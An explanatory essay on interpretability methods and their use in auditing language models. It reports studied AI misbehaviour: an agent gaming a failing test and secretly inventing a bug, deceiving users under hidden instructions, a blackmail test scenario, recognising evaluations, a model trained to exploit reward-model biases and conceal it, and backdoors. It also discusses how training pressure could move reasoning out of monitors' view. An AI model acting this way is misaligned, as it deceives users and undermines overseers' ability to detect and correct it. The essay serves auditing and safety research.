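Suppose "law" has an activation of 0.8, and the dot product of its vector and the vector for the word "court" is 5. "Law" then contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the total for "court". If "sport" has an activation of 0.3 and a dot product of 2, it adds 0.6, for a total of 4.6. Setting "law" to zero lowers the total by exactly 4, without the uncertainty about indirect effects that attribution graphs have.

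But this exact step comes after all the transformer's layers. Those layers may have already gone from "spider" to "eight", and the module would show only which concepts the resulting vector contains. To trace a concept's activation back to the prompt, Ismail and colleagues use integrated gradients, which averages the effects of small changes to the input. This can show that "webs" mattered, but not the steps between the prompt and the concept.

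Many of the concepts also have no names at first. The module has a set of "known" concepts, which Guide Labs has labelled in the training text, and a much larger set of "unknown" ones, which the model learns during training. The training objective pushes the unknown concepts to supply whatever the known ones leave out. If the last layer's vector is (5, 2) and the known concepts in the passage add up to (3, 0), the unknown concepts should add up to (2, 2), so that together they restore the original vector. This probably helps explain why the module reduces accuracy so little, because little information is lost when the unknown concepts closely match what the known ones leave out.

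The labels are fairly loose too. They record that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk of text, but not where. The model gives each token a probability for the concept, and training compares the label with the probability that at least one token has it:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

Three tokens at 0.5 each give 0.875, which is close to a "yes", so the model can match the label reasonably well without locating the concept.

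Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a finished model with about 33,000 known concepts and 100,000 that the model discovered. A third path, the residual, carries whatever neither kind captures. The December design had no separate residual path. On text not seen in training, the concepts supplied over 84% of the contribution to each token, so up to 16% bypassed them. The 84% includes both kinds of concept, so the share that bypassed the known concepts is larger by the amount the discovered ones contributed.

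Removing the residual had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks, which is decent evidence that the model doesn't rely on it for those tasks. The discovered concepts are the more important gap, because people named them after training, so they need the same checks as sparse autoencoder features. In Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), they include British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, typing errors and broken Unicode characters, which are sensible things for a language model to track.

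A post on the forum GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that Guide Labs is training the model on the same signal people will use to inspect it. The post warns that the model could then look interpretable even if the listed concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This objection seems half right. The concepts do affect the output, because the output is a sum of their contributions, but training activations to match labels can't guarantee that each one carries information only about its labeled concept. Steerling's activations are graded, so they can leak other information just as the X-ray scores can.

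Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs trained probes to detect the same concept from the concept path and from the rest, and the probes did better on the concept path at every model size. They take this as a sign that the concept path carries information the rest lacks. But they measured only the difference between the scores, which can be positive even when most of the information is in both places, as it would be if the probes scored 0.96 on one path and 0.90 on the other. They also found that the two paths became more independent as the models grew. This is more reassuring, since one might expect more information to bypass the bottleneck in a larger model.

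To measure how the module affects performance, they trained pairs of models with and without it, in three sizes and two designs, on the same data. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same within each pair, and the small penalty, which they call a "fixed tax", stayed roughly constant as the models grew. The comparison is well designed, but the module explains only the last step of the computation, so we can't infer from it how making the earlier steps readable would affect performance.

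### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make every step of a network's computation readable without giving the network any concepts to learn. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They allowed all the weights to be nonzero at first, then gradually fewer. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

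A zero weight is a missing connection, so when most of a network's weights are zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, the individual numbers in the residual stream. This makes it hard to spread one concept over many channels, as superposition would require.

To see whether this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted text equally well. When they removed only the circuit, the model did badly, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

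One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, as in print("hello"). The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

- In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- In a later layer, one attention head uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to attend, and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the current token.
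- If the copied value is positive, the model closes the string with a double mark. If it is negative, the model uses a single one.

Suppose that the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 and the four other tokens get 0. The head turns scores into shares using exponentials, so the opening mark's share is

e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 4) = 0.97

If the second neuron's signal is +1 for a double mark, the head copies about +0.97 for a double mark and about −0.97 for a single one. A person would probably say "I looked back at how the string opened and closed it the same way", which describes the circuit well. Finding the circuit didn't require training a replacement model, and no error terms hide part of the path.

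### Predicting the model's mistakes

The best evidence that these circuits match the computation comes from a second task, where the model has to predict whether a list closes with one square bracket or two. The model averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later attention head checks whether the average is high enough to mean a list inside a list. A person doing this by hand would probably add one at each opening bracket and subtract one at each closing bracket.

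The average falls as a list gets longer, even if the number of opening brackets stays the same. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, the same as one in 20. So the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and flat lists for nested ones when a comment before them contains stray opening brackets. Gao and colleagues tested both predictions, and the full model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also mistook long nested lists for flat ones.

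This is much more convincing than labels that look right, because the predictions concerned new inputs and could easily have failed. As with clock arithmetic, the readable algorithm differs from the one people would report. "It counts the brackets" would be a natural label for this circuit, but anyone who believed it would have been surprised by the mistakes. The evidence for dense models is weaker, since two different methods could both be weak on long lists.

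Gao and colleagues spent about a day describing each of three circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple. For the bracket task, they merged by hand some parts that seemed to do the same thing, and they warn that this can hide superposition. The main parts of that circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some parts that the description leaves out have another 1,217. In more complicated tasks, concepts were still spread across several nodes that also did other jobs. The researchers also caution that fixing activations at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

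One node can also carry several meanings, depending on how active it is. In the bracket circuit, one channel represents different depths by its level of activity, so knowing that it is active isn't enough to tell the depth. Still, training pressure is less of a worry here than with concept modules. Sparse training rewards good predictions made with few connections, not matches to anyone's labels, so it doesn't directly encourage activations that merely look like familiar concepts. Researchers add any labels after training, and those labels have to pass tests.

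### The price of sparse weights

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues expect this gap to shrink somewhat, partly because many neurons in their models never become active, which wastes training. But they think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. Making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. When they widened a model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its circuits got smaller and its predictions improved. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

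To learn about dense models anyway, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense one. At a given layer, each bridge converts activations between the two models in both directions. They also ran mixtures of the two models, with some layers from each, and trained these to match the dense model's original outputs. A researcher can then change a readable channel in the sparse model and use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model.

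Changing the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" channel from double to single made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. In a second test, the dense model had to end "return True" with a new line, not the colon that "while True" needs. Changing the corresponding channel made a colon more likely, but the effect was smaller. So the bridges can find directions in a dense model that control these choices. This doesn't show that the dense model uses the sparse model's circuit, because a network could have a direction for "double quotation mark" but compute and use it quite differently.

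A successor from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examines single weights in the sparse coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the ordinary dense model Pythia-70m. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. The paper adds that zeros are trivially easy to interpret, so a large fraction of all the weights can be explained. This is true but a little flattering, because in a network where 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, nearly all the weights count as explained before any analysis. The nonzero weights are also harder to explain, because a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each.

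### Training on a reflection that the model never gives

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment that changes what a model would say about its situation and checks whether this also changes the J-space, the part of the model's activations that represents words it is ready to say. Unlike sparse training, this method changes the training text and doesn't restrict the network.

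The researchers had a reason to expect this. They compared a Claude model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Both versions were given a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. Partway through the message, the J-lens list for the trained assistant included "unsafe" and "dangerous", while the list for the earlier version included "pain" and "now". The training seemed to have changed what the model represented as it processed the user's message, before it began to reply.

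In counterfactual reflection training, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on ten thousand tasks and stopped it at a random point in each. In one example, the model had just silenced a failing test by replacing a piece of code with a line that did nothing useful. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get an answer to train on, they showed the model twenty principles from the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution and asked it to apply them to the task in its own words. They then trained the model to give that answer without seeing the principles.

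The training covered only the answers to these questions. The model never saw a corrected version of its work, and in the tests nobody interrupted it.

One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent looked for software bugs, found none, and secretly created one by editing the code. The model had to continue each transcript by writing a progress report. The other test used 100 role-plays in which the model had hidden instructions to mislead the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to win a bigger fee. Another model scored each response for dishonesty, from 0 for openly disclosing the problem to 1 for fully going along with the deception.

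After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often on the J-lens lists for these tests, before the model had written anything. To see whether they mattered, the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second. The average dishonesty scores were:

| | Original model | After reflection training |
|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
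| Invented bug, words removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Hidden instructions, words removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the words undid about five-sixths of the improvement (0.15 of 0.18) and left the original model unchanged. This is good evidence that the new J-space content helped cause the improvement.

The second result is less clear. Removing the words worsened the trained model's score by 0.18, but it also worsened the original model's by 0.10, so some of the effect didn't come from the new training. The trained model still scored 0.25 better than the original, compared with 0.33 before the removal. By that measure, the words account for about a quarter of the improvement. Gurnee and colleagues say the rest may depend on words they didn't include or on changes the lens can't detect.

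I also want to see the effect of removing an equal number of *other* active words from the trained model. The original model is an imperfect control because it had less of this content to remove. Every case in the two tests contained something to confess, so a model that had learned to confess too readily would have scored just as well.

### When the readable part becomes a target

This training affects how much people can learn from reading Claude's internals, though that wasn't its purpose. If the word "honest" appears on a J-lens list in an ordinary model, it is slight evidence of what the model is doing. After training that encourages such words in any situation with a moral side, the same word is weaker evidence, because it may appear regardless of what the model does next. In the role-plays, the trained model still gave some dishonest responses, and finding "ethical" on a list would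 not by itself show which ones they were.

Stronger pressure could move reasoning out of the J-space. Nobody in these experiments penalized the model for having "fake" or "trick" on the list, but a developer might be tempted to. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives a reason to think the model could then represent those concepts elsewhere. According to the review, a concept should have one shared direction when many parts of the network use it, because those parts all need to find it in the same place. A concept that only one circuit produces and only one other circuit reads doesn't need the shared direction. A penalty on the readable words would favour these private arrangements, just as joint training favours the extra 0.05 in the score for bone spurs.

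## Using these readings to audit released models

Developers already use incomplete readings. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 for unintended behaviour before release, its researchers read the model's activations as well as its answers. A reading that is only partly right can still help an auditor. If it suggests that bad training data caused a strange behaviour, she can search the data, and if the suggestion is wrong, she loses only some time. A wrong reading does more harm when she has nothing else to check it against.

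### Turning an activation into a paragraph

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the tools from that audit. Like the oracle lens, a natural language autoencoder uses one network, the verbalizer, to put an activation into words and another, the reconstructor, to turn the words back into an activation. Both networks start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer is prompted to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a word's vector would normally go, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor produces a vector from those passages alone.

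The researchers train both networks on the squared error between that vector and the original. The reconstructor learns to get closer, and the verbalizer learns to write descriptions that lead to small errors. They report the result as

score = 1 − average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation

Every activation has length 1. Suppose the mean is (0, 0), an activation is (0.6, 0.8) and its reconstruction is (0, 0.8). The squared error is 0.36 and the squared distance from the mean is 1, so this activation scores 0.64. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

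An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that stopped partway and asked it what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They first trained both networks on its answers, which alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude's guesses about what models think thus shaped the descriptions from the start, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

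### How a false description can score well

This training does not reward true descriptions, so the two networks could develop a private code. In some early runs that skipped the first stage, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. To check the finished versions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the text.

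The reconstructor may not use every detail in the description. Suppose a passage is about Korea's Joseon dynasty and the description names a king the passage doesn't mention. If the reconstructor mainly uses "Korean history", the invented king barely affects the reconstruction. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it can infer a plausible king from an activation that contains only the dynasty.

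To measure how often this happens, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims in each description and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text. The verbalizers still made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved, so a higher reconstruction score doesn't mean a more truthful description.

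A claim is more likely to be true if it also appears in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim also tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varies too much to settle any single case. All these checks concern claims about what was in the text. We can't check in the same way whether the model was worried about getting caught, so claims of that kind could be more or less reliable than claims about the text.

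Interventions offer another check. The researchers took the description of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break in the carrot poem and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the poem then ended with "mouse" or "house". The change may simply have promoted those words.

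A second experiment avoids that problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and made the matching change to the activation, odd answers became much more common, and random changes had less effect. The edit didn't mention any particular answer, so the description seems to have captured something about how the model represented the reward. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

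### What the audit found

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such transcripts, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would later use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. They searched the training data and found such examples.

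In another test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked the model to do a sum with a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the reported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

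In both cases the autoencoder provided a hypothesis and other evidence confirmed it. Such confirmation is harder to get when the question is whether a model suspects it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Claude learns that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and its written reasoning contained no mention of a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

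To measure this more widely, the researchers described 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives these shares:

| Transcripts | Counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems | 26% |
| A test of whether Claude does damage while coding | 16% |
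| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

In the test for damage while coding, the model never wrote that it suspected anything. Of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool, 2 counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests.

The difference between tests and ordinary use is large, but its meaning is less clear. One description counted as showing awareness of being tested was "Consistent with swebench task format". The model could have recognized the format without believing it was being tested, or the verbalizer, which is a copy of Opus, could have recognized the format itself.

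Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to shift the model's belief directly by adding a direction for "this is a test" to its activations. This raised the share on all six tests they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it. Rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests did not raise the share on any of eleven tests, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance. The rewriting also removed the exam format, so that result fits either explanation.

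They don't claim that only the autoencoder can measure such suspicions. A linear probe might do it, and so might asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. They object to asking because the model could then reason afresh from the whole conversation, or lie.

### Finding a planted motive

Nobody knows how many problems the Opus audit missed. To measure misses, researchers need a model whose hidden problem they already know, and Anthropic had already built one from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of those biases and hide that it was doing so. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes because the documents described reward models as giving such recipes higher scores.

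The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the target and use whichever tools the researchers allowed. It won if its report showed that the target knew its habits exploited biases in reward models. With the autoencoder but no access to the training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Without the autoencoder, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, it got the target to write a recipe with chocolate and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases".

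The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The researchers had trained both tools on general text without the fake documents, because in a real audit nobody would know which documents to include. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the fake documents.

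The simplest method, searching the original training text, did well whenever it was available. The agent often found the fake study almost immediately by typing "reward model", and the new tool gave no benefit. Giving the agent the later training data as well made it less successful, because it mostly searched that data. The new tool did help in that case, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found.

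Two details limit how far this result generalizes. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the fake study. The phrase may therefore have come from the verbalizer's own memory instead of the activation. The source makes little difference to an auditor, but the phrase doesn't prove that the target was thinking about the study when it added the chocolate. The result also depended on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for this idea. Autoencoders for a layer two-thirds of the way through produced descriptions of individual habits that never mentioned reward models.

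### The J-lens, neurons and plain classifiers

The J-lens gave similar leads in Anthropic's alignment tests. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "leverage" and "panic" appeared on the lens's lists when the model's output contained nothing similar. "Reward" and "bias" appeared for a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for one inclined to write malicious code.

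The lens also picked up words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model seemed to recognize a test. When the researchers removed the directions for those words, some models showed malicious behaviour that they had not shown before. This experiment is more informative than a list of words because it connects the words to what the model did. If a model behaves well partly because it has recognized the test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. The lens's advantage over simple methods can still be small. In the outside test on a small Qwen model, it did only slightly better than counting words.

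In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested single neurons in open models. They chose neurons by the passages that activate them, by automated descriptions and by J-lens words. For detecting harmful text, these neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Using single neurons also avoids the need to label data or train a second network.

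To audit fine-tuned models, the two researchers compared each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only after a particular trigger. The researchers also tested methods of "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so an auditor who only questioned the model could easily have concluded that it was gone.

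Sparse autoencoders had already compared poorly with plain classifiers in 2025. The usual plain classifier is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Subhash Kantamneni, later one of the lead researchers on natural language autoencoders, and colleagues compared the two in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They tested conditions in which a ready-made list of concepts ought to help, such as very few examples, mislabelled examples, or test data unlike the training data. Sparse autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers brought no consistent improvement.

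Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. It announced in its report series, *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. A probe can use everything in the activation, but a sparse autoencoder loses part of it and may split the relevant concept among several features.

These comparisons are a little unfair to sparse autoencoders, because probes need labelled examples of what they detect and sparse autoencoders don't. A probe is probably the better choice for someone who already knows what to look for. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a high score, and that need little enough computation to run while the model works. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to be better at finding things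 nobody had thought to look for. The benchmark with the hidden motive tested that, though on only one model, and they didn't help there either.

### Two teams change course

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that experience had led their team at Google DeepMind to move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real goal. For example, finding a motive that someone planted in a model can stand in for finding one that nobody planted.

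*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, probing, steering and reading the chain of thought first, and inventing something more complicated only when those fail. Neel Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead", according to a summary by Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. Nanda does not think interpretability is useless, but in a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says that models are too messy to understand well enough to give "robust guarantees".

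Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail.

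One reason to use these readings is that what models write may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in the real world, including by attacking computer systems. Investigators then want to know what the model was "thinking", and they can't wait for a complete theory of networks.

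Critics of this turn worry about what it will leave undiscovered. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to supply one before they had a theory. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that when researchers judge interpretability by its scores against simple methods, work survives if it raises a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. It gives natural language autoencoders as an example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the verbalizer can invent the very thoughts people want to monitor.

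### Whether an incomplete reading is enough

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in their 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that the original aim was mistaken. They compare networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, which nobody explains by following each part. A terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to understand. They would rather start from large-scale patterns in a model's activations. A probe for cheating already does something close to this.

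Cammarata thinks the parts of a neural network are readable, and that the outlook is "far better than I'd feared". He wants researchers to study a network's neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running more experiments than people could. He disagrees with Hendrycks and Hiscott about whether readable parts add up to an explanation that people can follow. Further research could settle this, but his evidence so far is mostly about the individual parts.

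An auditor can use a positive finding before that argument is settled. The descriptions of Opus 4.6 included invented details, but the malformed training data was real. The reading only had to be accurate enough for someone to know where to look. Accuracy matters much more when there is no independent way to check a reading, as with a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

A reading that shows no problem is reassuring only if the method would probably have detected one. Natural language autoencoders can miss even what a model openly writes. In the blackmail test, the descriptions mentioned Opus 4.6's suspicion of being tested less often than the model itself wrote about it. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Each description takes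 about 500 tokens to write, so reading every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A model may also be unable to put some things into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor, even when other methods can detect them.

The benchmark gives a rough idea of how weak the evidence from a clean audit can be. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden motive, and an auditor finds it 15% of the time with no false alarms. She catches 15 models and passes the other 985, of which 85 have a hidden motive. The rate among the models she passes is 8.6%, compared with 10% before the audit. If she could audit each model ten times, with an independent 15% chance of finding the motive each time, she would miss only about 20 of the 100. But repeated attempts with the same tool are unlikely to be independent. If she trained the autoencoder on a layer where the motive doesn't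 show up, as happened with the layer two-thirds of the way through Haiku, ten attempts may do no better than one.
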